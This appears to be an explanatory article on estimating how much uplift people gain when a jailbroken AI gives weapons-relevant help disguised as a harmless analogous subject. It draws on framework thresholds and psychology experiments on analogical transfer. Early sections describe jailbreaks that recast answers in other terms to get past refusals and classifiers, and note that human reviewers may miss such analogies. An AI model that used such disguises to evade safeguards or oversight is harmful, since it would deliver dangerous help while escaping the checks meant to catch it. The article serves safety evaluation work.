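# Measuring real uplift when harmful knowledge arrives only through an analogous domain

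## What uplift means, and what changes when the answer is about another subject

In AI safety, uplift is how much better people do at a task with a given form of help than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. The term comes up most often in discussions of weapons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many questions in chemistry and biology, and the companies that build them worry that a model could help someone with little training make a chemical or biological weapon. They therefore train their models to refuse questions that could help with this, and add filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. Some users get past these safeguards, and the answer they get may be phrased in terms of a harmless subject that shares its structure with the dangerous one. Whether that answer would help a person without expertise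 much depends on people as well as models, and psychologists were studying parts of this question long before chatbots existed.

### Uplift is a difference

Most researchers who measure uplift use a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the help. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running such trials on language models. They define a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to or use of an AI system affects people's performance on a task relative to a control group. They add that "uplift" is something of a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. The baseline in such a study is whatever the control group has to work with.

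A correct answer can easily produce no uplift. Suppose 200 people who have never adjusted a bicycle's gears each get a bicycle that shifts badly, a set of tools and an afternoon. One hundred may use only the internet, and 60 of them get the gears to shift cleanly. The other hundred may also use an AI model, and 60 of them succeed too. A professional mechanic finds no mistakes in the model's instructions. The uplift is 60% minus 60%, or zero percentage points, although everyone in the second group had a correct answer. Perhaps the instructions repeat what free videos already explain, or perhaps the 40 who fail understand the instructions but cannot feel when the cable is tight enough.

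Now suppose that the control group has no internet, only the leaflet that came with the bicycle, and that 25 of its members succeed. The AI group's 60 successes now represent an uplift of 35 points, even though the model hasn't changed. An uplift figure is therefore close to meaningless without its baseline, and baselines in this field change quickly. One difficulty Paskov and colleagues list is that AI tools have become part of everyday work, so members of a control group can often get access to one with little effort.

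Users also change over time. One of the interviewed experts complained that studies conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial measures current use, but people deciding whether to release a model usually want to know about later use. The difference could be large when the model's answer takes some skill to interpret.

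### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen the conversation and block what looks harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Its main concern is universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work across many questions. That focus also makes sense for uplift, because a long practical project raises dozens of questions, many of them impossible to foresee at the start, and a trick that works only once leaves the person stuck at the next question.

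Developers, including Anthropic, have publicly reported jailbreaks that disguise the model's answers as being about harmless subjects, and have found that such disguises can make the model less accurate.

When a tester records a successful jailbreak, a model has produced some text, but nobody has yet built or repaired anything with it. The bicycle example shows how much work can remain even when the text is plain and correct, and disguised text adds to that work.

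### Water in pipes, current in wires

Teachers often explain electric circuits by comparing them with water in pipes. The water is the source domain, the subject in which the help is phrased, and the circuit is the target domain, the subject in which the learner has to act. The correspondence is the list of which element stands for which. Here, the pump stands for the battery, the pipe for the wire, water pressure for voltage, the rate of flow for current, and a narrow stretch of pipe for a resistor.

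Say a beginner wants to run two lamps off one battery so that either lamp can go off while the other stays lit. The plain answer, in the terms of the target domain, is to connect each lamp, with its own switch, separately across the two terminals of the battery. An analogous answer, given entirely in terms of water, is to run one loop of pipe from the pump through the first waterwheel and back, and another loop through the second wheel and back, with a valve in each loop. The advice is sound, and an electrician who knew it was about wiring lamps would see at once what to do, but the beginner has four steps to get through.

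The beginner must first notice that a passage about waterwheels is relevant to lamps. Someone who asked about lamps and knows that the reply is in other terms already knows this, but someone who finds the same passage in a plumbing book still has to make the connection. Psychologists distinguish hinted transfer, where the experimenter tells people that an earlier example is relevant, from spontaneous transfer, where people have to see this for themselves. Experiments that compare the two are the main evidence on noticing.

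The next step is to match the elements. Matching the pump to the battery is easy. The return pipe is harder, because a learner who does not know that a battery needs a complete path back to its other terminal has nothing to match it to. Matching depends on knowledge of the target domain, which a novice (a person with little or no training or practice in it) lacks. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people know that the analogy applies but still have to work it out, and from comparisons of novices with experts.

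Then the learner has to adapt the solution, since no two subjects match in every respect. An open valve lets water through, but an open switch stops the current, so a learner who copies "open the valve" word for word will turn the circuit off. Quantities don't carry over either. A learner can't work out how thick a wire should be from a pipe's diameter in millimetres. Some facts about the target also have no counterpart in the answer. A waterwheel turns whichever way the water runs, so a reader can't learn from it that a light-emitting diode lights only when connected the right way round. Relevant evidence on adaptation includes experiments with problems whose solutions need changing, reviews of far transfer (the use of learning in a setting that differs in subject, place, time or purpose), and observations of scientists who use analogies in their daily work.

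Last, the learner has to carry out the solution by stripping the wires, making joints that hold and finding any that come loose. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually gain by practice or from a teacher. The evidence on this step comes from trials in which people do the physical work, and from the history of weapons programmes that had the documents and still struggled. Someone given a plain answer also has to carry out the solution, so this step limits the value of both kinds of help.

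Tests of AI outputs, in which nobody acts on the answer, bear on whether the disguised answer is correct, which comes before all four steps. If the answer is wrong, a reader can do everything right and still fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that four in five people get through each step. With the plain answer, they only have to carry it out, so 80 of 100 finish. With the analogous answer, they have to get through all four steps, so about 41 finish (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If they know from the start that the answer applies, three steps remain and about 51 finish. These figures assume the steps are independent, which they surely are not. A person who matches the elements well probably also adapts well, which would raise the figures. So would the chance to ask the model again. Still, fairly modest difficulty at each step is enough to nearly halve the number who succeed.

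### How the companies word "meaningful" help

Large AI companies publish frameworks that set out how much help is too much, and for whom. These frameworks name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the companies consider stronger safeguards necessary. Two examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For chemical and biological weapons, each has one threshold for known weapons and one for new ones.

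| Threshold | What the model does | Who receives the help | Baseline in the threshold's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "significantly help" create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | none |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 (given as an example) |
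| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | an expert, or nobody | none |

Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" is defined by a number. A researcher who found that a model raised novices' success from 5% to 10% on a harmless stand-in task requiring similar skills could not tell from these definitions whether the increase was large enough to qualify. "Counterfactual" is more useful because it refers to help that the person would not otherwise have had, which is what "uplift" means.

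Trial results and OpenAI's threshold use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with what people could do in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while a trial run in 2026 compares them with today's internet, where search engines write their own AI answers. A trial could therefore find very little uplift over its control group and still leave open whether the model far exceeds what people could do in 2021. The older date is useful because otherwise each new model would look harmless next to the one before it.

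Who receives the answer matters even more when it arrives by analogy. Both companies assume the recipient has some background, but Anthropic's example of a basic technical background would include a civil engineer or an astronomer, whereas OpenAI wants the background to be relevant. An astronomer knows plenty of physics that an analogy could use as its source domain, but may know almost nothing about growing cells. The results of a trial of analogous answers could therefore depend heavily on which definition was used to recruit participants.

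A company's decision to place a model at one of these levels gives outsiders little evidence of how much uplift the model provides, because the company may reasonably choose the level as a precaution. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in biological and chemical risk.

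The wording also keeps changing. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs", and revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still sorts biological evaluations into High and Critical. Google DeepMind uses the word "uplift" in the names of its levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first level for these weapons concerned actors with low to medium resources, without specifying their education.

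None of the thresholds in the table depends on the form in which help arrives. In discussing safeguards, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that theirs are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". By that standard, an analogous answer matters to the extent that it helps someone do the task, and the natural comparison is the plain answer to the same question. The retained share is the uplift from the analogous answer divided by the uplift from the plain one. Suppose that 40 of 100 people manage a task with the internet alone, 80 with the internet and the plain answer, and 51 with the internet and the analogous answer. The uplift falls from 40 points to 11, so the retained share is 11 divided by 40, or about 28%. Dividing 51 by 80 would give nearly two thirds, but that counts the people who would have succeeded with the internet alone. If the analogy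 misled people so that only 35 succeeded, the share would be negative. If the plain answer gave no uplift, the share would be undefined.

The share of the plain answer's value that survives the change of subject may differ from person to person. A team of recent PhDs may translate an analogous answer with little trouble and yet gain few points from it, because they could have managed most of the task anyway. A novice has more to gain from the plain answer but less of the knowledge needed to recover it from an analogous one. A study therefore needs to find out both how much of the value survives and for whom.

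## Experiments on whether people notice that an analogy applies

Psychologists measure how often people miss a useful analogy by giving everyone an example and then a problem it could help solve, but giving only some of them a hint. People usually do better with the hint. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that this result means bringing the example to mind is a real part of the task, and one that people struggle to do alone.

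### The general and the doctor

Many of these experiments use a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a malignant stomach tumour, and the doctor cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and together are strong enough to destroy it. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this solution, and the experimenter had prompted both.

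Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same structure as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a dictator's fortress, which needs the whole army. Roads lead to the fortress from many directions, but the dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour.

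Gick and Holyoak's first experiments tested whether people could use the story when told to. Ten students read it and then worked on the doctor's problem aloud. All ten arrived at the converging rays, though three did so only after the experimenter reminded them to look back at the story. None of the ten students without the story found the solution. Because an experimenter's questions could unintentionally steer people, Gick and Holyoak repeated the test with printed booklets. This time 76% of the 47 students with the story gave at least a partial version of the solution, compared with 8% of the 50 without it. With a version of the story in which the general split the army for a different reason, to let the whole country see a parade, the figure was 49%.

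In a third experiment, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem themselves before turning to the doctor's. Twenty-two of them thought of splitting the army. Only nine of those 22 then suggested converging rays, although the instructions encouraged everyone to use the first problem as a hint.

Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would use the general's story without a hint. They had 27 students memorize three stories, with the general's in the middle, in what looked like a memory test. After a short break, the students got the doctor's problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it (20%), but two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so possibly only one of the 15 noticed the analogy. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, since both groups had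 recalled about three quarters of the general's story.

The fifth experiment left out the two irrelevant stories and eventually gave everyone the hint, so it measured the same people's success before and after the hint. Among 37 students, 43% had the solution before the hint (two of them before they had even read the story) and 76% had it by the end. Twenty of the 37 had started on the doctor's problem before they read about the general, much like someone who is stuck on a repair and then comes across a useful article. Already having the problem in mind did not make them more likely to notice that the story was relevant. Of these students, 35% found the solution after reading the story but before the hint, compared with 41% of those who read the story first.

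Later papers summarize these results in three round numbers. Pedone (2001) reports that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with the story alone, and roughly a further 50% after a hint. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) puts the rate after a hint at about 75%. The 30% is the roughest figure, because the two 1980 experiments that withheld the hint found 20% and 43%. Against a baseline of 10%, the story raises the solution rate by roughly 65 points among people who know that it may help and by about 20 points among people who have to realize this for themselves. Around 70% of the story's benefit is therefore lost if nobody mentions that it is relevant.

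### What makes an example come to mind

Holyoak and Koh suspected that the general's story was easy to overlook because armies are so unlike X-rays. They tested this at the University of Michigan, where some sections of the introductory psychology course used a textbook that explained Duncker's problem and others did not. Three to seven days after discussing the problem in class, 21 students came to the laboratory and read about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would shatter the glass around it. Nobody mentioned the course, yet 81% proposed aiming several weak lasers from different directions. Only one of ten students from the other sections did. Of the four textbook students who missed the solution, three could not solve Duncker's problem either, so they had probably never learned it.

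The lightbulb story resembles the doctor's problem in two ways. The surface likeness is that lasers are like X-rays, though the plan would work as well with another kind of beam. The structural likeness is that a strong beam would damage the target's surroundings, which is the reason for using several weak beams. To separate the effects of these likenesses, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the lightbulb story and had 15 or 16 students read each one, do some unrelated reasoning problems, and then try to solve the doctor's problem. Two versions replaced the laser with an ultrasound machine, and two removed the risk to the glass, so that the laboratory used several machines only because each was too weak alone.

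| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, glass at risk | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, glass at risk | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the instrument hurt performance about as much as changing the reason. After the hint, changing the instrument made little difference (68% with lasers, 64% with ultrasound), but changing the reason still lowered performance (78% against 54%). *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner and Rattermann, 1991) similarly distinguishes what brings an old story to mind from what makes it useful once it is remembered.

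An analogous answer differs from the plain one most visibly in its surface features, since it describes different objects. These results suggest that surface differences do little to hinder a reader who knows that the answer applies, while a poor structural fit hinders readers considerably whether they know it or not. The evidence for the first claim is thin, however, because Holyoak and Koh changed only one surface feature. They warned that changing several at once might make the elements harder to match, especially for people too inexperienced to tell which differences matter.

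Comparing examples also helps, and it helps more than being told the principle. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that adding a sentence stating the principle behind the general's plan helped little when people read only one story. Of those given only a diagram, just 7% reached the solution before a hint. People did markedly better when they read a second story, about a fire chief who has a ring of firefighters throw their buckets at a blaze all at once, and then described how the two stories were alike. Adding the statements and diagrams also became useful once people had two stories.

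*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested whether reading two relevant stories was enough or whether people also had to compare them. It divided 77 students into four groups. Before a hint, 47% of those who compared two stories solved the doctor's problem. Only 16% of those who read the same stories without comparing them did, no better than people who read a single story. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74% respectively, so the advantage was gone. Comparing the stories helped people notice that the analogy applied, but seems not to have helped people who already knew.

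The benefit was easily lost. When Catrambone and Holyoak put half an hour of unrelated questionnaires between the stories and the problem, the share of people who solved it before a hint fell to about 10%, the same as for people who had read no story. Waiting a week lowered it hardly any further. Spencer and Weisberg had found much the same in 1986, when students read the stories for an experimenter and then met the problem as a class demonstration by their instructor. The change of setting seems to cause most of the drop.

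It took a good deal of teaching before most students used the analogy without a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak asked students pointed questions about the goal, obstacle and method in each story, showed them model answers, and gave them a third problem of the same kind, about an aquarium. They also reworded the doctor's problem to say that the rays must reach the tumour all at once, an idea the stories share. In one group that received all of this, 53% solved the problem without a hint, compared with 10% of a group that got the reworded problem but vaguer questions and no aquarium problem. Spending half an hour on an unrelated task before the doctor's problem had no effect on the results. In a last experiment, 17 of 23 students (74%) solved the problem without a hint a week later. Whether the third example was a story to read or a problem to solve made no reliable difference, though with groups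 of 11 and 12 people, only a large difference would have shown up.

Kubricht, Lu and Holyoak (2017) added animations to the written source and compared them with still diagrams. The animations helped most among people with low scores on a test of abstract reasoning, apparently because those people then understood the source better. This fits the results on comparison, which also suggest that readers who understand why the general's plan works are more likely to remember it when they work on the doctor's problem.

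### How rare is noticing, really?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* describes two influential early claims that researchers later disputed. The first is that people often fail to think of useful examples that they demonstrably remember. The second is that when people are reminded of something, it is usually because of a surface similarity.

Some grounds for dispute were already in Holyoak and Koh's own table, where structure guides recall about as strongly as surface does. More recent work suggests that recall depends on what people have in mind at the time, as well as on what they learned earlier. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that people who compare two examples of a principle become better at retrieving older cases that share it, even cases they learned long before without comparing examples. *Promoting Spontaneous Analogical Transfer by Idealizing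 Target Representations* (Trench, Tavernini and Goldstone, 2017) also starts from the finding that an abstract view of the current problem helps people recall old cases whose surface is different. On this account, structural likeness can guide recall well once a person has seen the structure, but students who spend a few minutes on a story about a general mostly haven't seen it.

The experimental results also don't fit the history of science, in which scientists have drawn many distant analogies without a hint. Goldwater (2021) calls this a critical inconsistency in the research. It may arise partly because scientists know their own problems far better than a student knows Duncker's.

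People may use a clue without knowing it, so asking them whether they noticed it could miss some transfer. Gick and Holyoak discuss a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier brushed against one string as if by accident and set it swinging. Many people then solved the problem by attaching a weight to a string to make a pendulum, but few reported using the clue. In Gick and Holyoak's own experiments, by contrast, most of those who solved the problem without a hint said that the story had helped.

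Despite these findings, the basic result still stands for novices with one unfamiliar example. Ormerod and MacGregor (2017), in *Enabling spontaneous analogy through heuristic change*, wrote that demonstrations of spontaneous transfer are rare. *Individual Differences in Spontaneous Analogical Problem-Solving* also compared groups with and without a hint. Spontaneous solutions were again rare, but they were more common among people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

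### Which rate fits a disguised answer

Someone who asks an AI model about one subject in terms of another usually knows already that the reply applies, and which reply it is. Holyoak and Koh make the same point about classrooms. When a teacher uses water flow to explain electricity, the student doesn't have to retrieve the analogy from memory. The comparable students in these experiments are the ones who got a hint, so the 30% doesn't show that analogous answers from a model would usually be of little use to most people.

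If anything, the hinted students had less help than a person with a saved conversation, who can reread it. They knew only that a story might help, not which parts of it corresponded to which parts of the problem, and in the fourth and fifth experiments they had to work from memory.

No group in these experiments got the plain answer, which would be a single sentence about several weak rays. If nearly everyone could have repeated that sentence, the uplift from the plain answer would be about 90 points over the 10% baseline. The retained share would then be 65 divided by 90, or about 72%, for people who know that the story applies, and 20 divided by 90, or about 22%, for people left to notice it themselves. An assessment that used the spontaneous rate would therefore understate the help by a factor of more than three. This error is dangerous because it would make a leak look less serious than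 it was.

But the kind of hint matters. Trench, Rivas and colleagues, in *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*, found that when people were busy solving a problem, prompting them to search for analogous situations did not help them recall more than they did spontaneously. The hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students pointed them to a few particular stories. A vague belief that something one once read might be relevant is a much weaker aid, so the spontaneous rate may be a better estimate of how often someone with only that belief would notice the analogy.

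The lower figure is the right one to use in three situations. One is when the reader never asked for the answer. If somebody posts a disguised answer online without saying what it is about, a later reader is in the same position as the students who memorized a story about a general and were then given a problem about a doctor. In the lamp example, with made-up odds of four in five at each step, 51 of 100 beginners finished when they knew from the start that the answer applied. If only three in ten noticed that it applied, about 15 would finish.

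Long projects are harder because a person may know that a conversation about water is really about wiring and still not connect one remark in it with a fault that appears days later. If the model mentioned that a partly blocked pipe slows the wheel, and a lamp glows dimly the following week, the beginner has to remember that remark and suspect a dirty contact. Knowing that the whole conversation applies helps, but less than being told which sentence to reread. Performance can fade even with a hint. In Catrambone and Holyoak's experiment with the long questionnaire, the total solution rate dropped from 65% after half an hour to 42% after a week. With the doctor's problem reworded, the drop was too small to be reliable. Their students had no notes, so the loss would probably be smaller for someone who kept the text.

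An AI company employee who reviews conversations for misuse gets no hint that an analogy is present and sees only a discussion of some harmless subject. Reviewers have an advantage over the students because they are looking for misuse, but the finding by Trench and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a general intention to look for analogies helps much. A reviewer could therefore miss an analogy that is fairly obvious to the person who asked for it. However, none of the participants in these experiments did a reviewer's job, and an expert reviewer might do far better than a student.

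### Undergraduates and one bright idea

Nearly all the figures above come from American undergraduates, many of them at one university, who took part for course credit or a few dollars. The groups were often tiny. Gick and Holyoak's contrast between 92% and 20% comes from 27 people, and although a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, the exact percentages could easily have differed by ten or fifteen points. Most participants worked for less than an hour. Someone with a strong motive and several months might notice analogies that they missed, so the spontaneous rates may be too low for such a person.

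The hinted rates, by contrast, probably overstate how well people could use an analogy in practice, because the task was forgiving. Students succeeded by writing down an idea, and in the 1980 experiments they were told to list even ideas they later rejected. They didn't have to choose the angles, set the dose or operate a machine. A high hinted rate also doesn't show that people adapt a solution correctly when the two domains differ in an important way, since the doctor's problem requires very little adaptation.

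Most importantly, Duncker's puzzle is almost solved once a person has a single insight. Gick and Holyoak cautioned against generalizing from one problem and a few stories, and thought it less clear that analogies would help with problems solved in a series of separate steps. Most practical work is of that kind. The evidence they had was mixed. Hayes and Simon (1977) had found that practice on one version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, helped people with another version described in different terms. Reed, Ernst and Banerji (1974) had studied two puzzles about ferrying travellers across a river that can be solved with roughly the same sequence of moves. Solving one gave people no measurable advantage on the other unless the experimenters told them which travellers in the first corresponded to which in the second.

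## Experiments on applying an analogy once the correspondence is known

Telling people which elements correspond removes only part of the difficulty, because they still have to adapt the solution to the new subject. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, separated adapting the solution from matching the elements by giving some students the correspondence and recording their mistakes.

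### Plants and marching bands

Their source was a word problem about a couple buying plants for a vegetable garden. Grouping the plants in 10s, 4s or 5s would leave 2 over, and grouping them in 6s would leave none. The students had to find the smallest number of plants that fits. The written method they received was to find the lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5 (20), list its multiples (20, 40, 60, 80), add 2 to each, and pick the first result divisible by 6 (42).

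Later the students had 15 minutes to solve a problem about a marching band. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person left over, rows of 5 leave nobody, and the band has between 45 and 200 members. The garden method works too. The lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is 24, and adding 1 to its multiples gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. Of these, only 145 is in the range and divisible by 5.

Novick and Holyoak divided 75 undergraduates into four groups, which differed only in what they heard about the garden problem at this point.

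| Hint given with the band problem | Students who fully carried the method over |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The garden problem is similar, so use its method | 35% |
| The same hint, plus which things correspond (band members are like plants) | 37% |
| The same hint, plus which numbers correspond (12, 8 and 3 are like 10, 4 and 5) | 50% |

Telling students which things corresponded barely helped, apparently because they could see that for themselves. In a pilot study, several who got this hint after failing said they already knew it. Telling students which numbers matched helped more, but half of those who were told still failed, though most of these (40% of the group) applied part of the method. Forgetting explains little of this, since nine of the 11 pilot participants who never solved the band problem could still recall the garden method up to two hours after learning it.

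These figures allow a rough estimate of the retained share. The written method was a plain answer to the garden problem, and 75 of 88 people (85%) understood it. Novick and Holyoak excluded the other 13. Almost none of the students knew the method beforehand. If a plain answer to the band problem would have worked for everyone who understood the garden one, the retained share was about 50% for students who had the matching numbers and 35% for those who knew only that the garden problem applied.

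That estimate concerns use of the method. The hints made no reliable difference to how many students got the correct answer, and about 60% solved the band problem overall. Students can also solve it by testing multiples of 12 or of 5, which takes longer (8.8 minutes on average, against 6.2 with the garden method) but fits easily into 15 minutes. In a second experiment, with 132 students, Novick and Holyoak cut the time to seven minutes per problem, and the better hint now improved accuracy. Students given the matching numbers got 55% of answers right, compared with 38% for students told only which things correspond. An analogy that people apply successfully may therefore produce no uplift if they also have a slower method and enough time to use it.

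The second experiment also gave students more favorable conditions. They reread the garden problem and its solution for four minutes, then tried two similar problems, the band problem and one about bagging cookies. Even so, 32% of those told which numbers matched failed to apply the method to either problem. Adding the reasons for each correspondence didn't reliably help. Students weren't confused about what matched what, since those told only which things matched could supply 90% of the number matches themselves when asked afterwards.

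### Where the method breaks

Across both experiments, 54% of the students who tried to adapt the method made at least one mistake. Only 3% of mistakes came from putting the wrong numbers into the old steps, while 86% came when students had to produce something that does not appear in the new problem, such as the common multiple or the list built from it. Some students added the leftover person too early and listed multiples of 25 instead of 24. Others doubled each number and wrote 24, 48, 96. Many left a step out.

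One of the rarer mistakes, listing too few multiples, is especially relevant to disguised answers. The written solution to the garden problem listed four multiples, but the band problem needs six. Of the students who listed too few, 88% stopped at three or four, apparently because they copied the length of the example's list as if it were part of the method.

Mathematical skill predicted success better than skill at analogies did. How well students carried the method over correlated modestly (0.33) with their scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, but not reliably with their scores on a standard test of verbal analogies. Novick and Holyoak suggest that students who already knew the component operations well could keep them in mind while fitting them together. On this evidence, someone good at seeing parallels but weak in the target domain would have trouble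 applying an analogous answer.

Follow-up questions may help some people who get stuck. When eight students worked on the band problem aloud, the experimenter asked helpful questions whenever they got stuck, without telling them what to do, and six eventually succeeded. A person who can return to an AI model has a similar chance to recover. However, the experimenter could see the student's work on the band problem, while a model that is discussing only gardens can't easily spot a mistake someone makes with a band.

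Using an analogy once may also make the next use easier. After the band problem, Novick and Holyoak asked students to describe what the two solutions had in common, and later gave them a harder problem about seashells with no hint. Of those who had written good descriptions, 77% at least partly used the method, compared with 20% of those who had written poor ones. More able students probably did better at both tasks, so the comparison can't show how much writing a description helped.

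### The same puzzle in another story

The students with the band problem had to translate, but the terms of a problem can make it hard even without translation. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Hayes and Simon rewrote it in the 1970s as stories about three monsters holding globes. In one story the monsters pass the globes to each other, and in the other they change the sizes of the globes they hold. Each position and move in one version has an exact counterpart in the other. Yet Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) recount in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people took about twice as long to solve the version with changing sizes. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried more versions and found that the hardest took 16 times as long as the original discs and pegs, about 29 minutes compared with under two.

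Memory seems to be the main reason. To pass a globe, people only have to compare globes that already exist, but to change a globe's size, they have to imagine the new size, hold it in mind, and compare it with the others. Kotovsky and Kushmerick used a computer model that could hold only about five items in memory at once to account for people's moves. In every version, people spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they knew the rules well enough to plan two moves together, they finished in about a minute, at much the same speed whatever the story.

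Changing only the names has little effect on difficulty. Greeno (1974) and Jeffries and colleagues (1977) replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a river-crossing puzzle with other pairs, such as elves and men, and solving times did not measurably change. An analogous answer could therefore be nearly as easy to work with as a plain one if the source domain expresses each operation simply, but far slower to work with if the reader has to picture things that would be visible in the target domain. Having the answer in print and a pencil to work with can make up for part of that difficulty. The 16-to-1 ratio does not estimate how much disguise slows a reader, because these people worked within one story throughout and never had to translate it.

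Familiarity also matters. *Familiarity Working Memory, and Transfer in a Problem-Solving Task* compared the discs with a version about exchanging clothes and one about an unfamiliar tea ceremony. Participants did as well with the clothes as with the discs, and practice on either helped them with later versions. They did worse with the tea ceremony, and practice on it didn't carry over.

With enough practice, people can benefit from shared structure that they can't put into words. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions of the puzzle, all with a similar screen layout. Solving times fell from one version to the next, although only two people could accurately describe the similarity. This kind of transfer is probably less important for disguised answers, because people who read a few paragraphs about another subject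 don't practice that subject.

### Algebra, physics and the direction of transfer

The same two subjects can also give very different results depending on which one people learn first. An arithmetic progression is a sequence that grows by a constant amount, such as a child's weekly allowance that starts at 50 cents and rises by 25 cents each birthday. The speed of a train that starts at 30 metres per second and gains 5 metres per second every second follows the same rule. In both cases, the formula is the starting value plus the number of increases times the size of each, so the allowance is $2.75 after nine birthdays and the train's speed is 60 metres per second after six seconds.

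Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, taught 12 high-ability ninth-graders either the algebra topic or the physics topic. The next day they gave each student three problems from the other topic without mentioning any connection. The six who had learned algebra used their new formulas on 13 of 18 physics problems. The six who had learned physics used theirs on only 2 of 18 algebra problems, both solved by the same student.

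Bassok and Holyoak attribute the difference to how schools teach the two topics. Algebra students learn that the formulas work for any quantity, such as dollars or seats in an auditorium. Physics students learn formulas for moving bodies, with symbols for speed and acceleration and units that tie each result to motion. The one physics student who made the connection had to translate piece by piece. In a problem about a tree whose trunk widens by a constant amount each month, she treated the first diameter as "like the beginning speed" and wondered aloud whether this was legitimate. In the next problem, about metal rods, she spoke of a "first amount", which suggests that she was already turning the physics formula into a general one.

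Two further experiments support this explanation. Algebra students still transferred their method when all their examples came from one area, such as money, so varied examples were not essential. Transfer to physics was worse when the physics problems appeared within a discussion of motion.

An analogous answer usually resembles the physics lesson, since it comes with the objects and units of its source domain. A reader who can restate it in general terms is closer to the algebra students. But nobody in these experiments knew that the topics were related, and a hint might have helped the physics students a lot. Their failure to transfer also did them little harm, because they fell back on ordinary arithmetic and got 94% of the new problems right, the same as the algebra students. They lost time mainly on the problem that asked for a total, which took them 3.9 minutes compared with 2.1 for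 the algebra students.

### Taking too much from an analogy

The students in these experiments mostly carried over too little, but people can also carry over features that don't belong in the target domain. Gentner and Gentner (1983) found that students tend to think of electric current as flowing water or moving crowds, and that the analogy systematically influences how they solve circuit problems. Water is a good guide to many circuits, but a learner who relies on it might expect electricity to run out of a cut wire as water runs out of a cut hose. Spiro and colleagues (1989) argued that such errors can last, and that a simple analogy that first helps a beginner grasp a complex concept can later get in the way of understanding it properly.

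The risk is greater when similar objects have different roles in the two subjects. Day and Goldstone (2011), in *Analogical Transfer From a Simulated Physical System*, review experiments in which such mismatches made people perform worse than if they had seen no example. Their own experiments tested whether people carry over a strategy that suits a different goal. Participants first controlled a simulated ball that swung between two elastic bands, using a fan that blew to the right. They had to run the fan only while the ball was moving right to make it swing further, or only while it was moving left to bring it to rest. They then managed the population of a city by deciding when to advertise. The same equations governed both simulations, but the second showed only text and numbers.

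People did better with the city when its goal matched their earlier goal with the ball than when it called for the opposite strategy. Both groups had trained on the ball, so part of the gap may be because the mismatched goal hurt performance. Surprisingly, people who reported seeing the analogy did better overall but were no more likely than others to carry over the strategy. If people can carry over a strategy without recognizing the analogy, they may also have trouble noticing when an analogy is misleading them. A disguised answer that suits a slightly different goal could then leave its reader worse off than if they had used only the internet.

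### Structure and particulars

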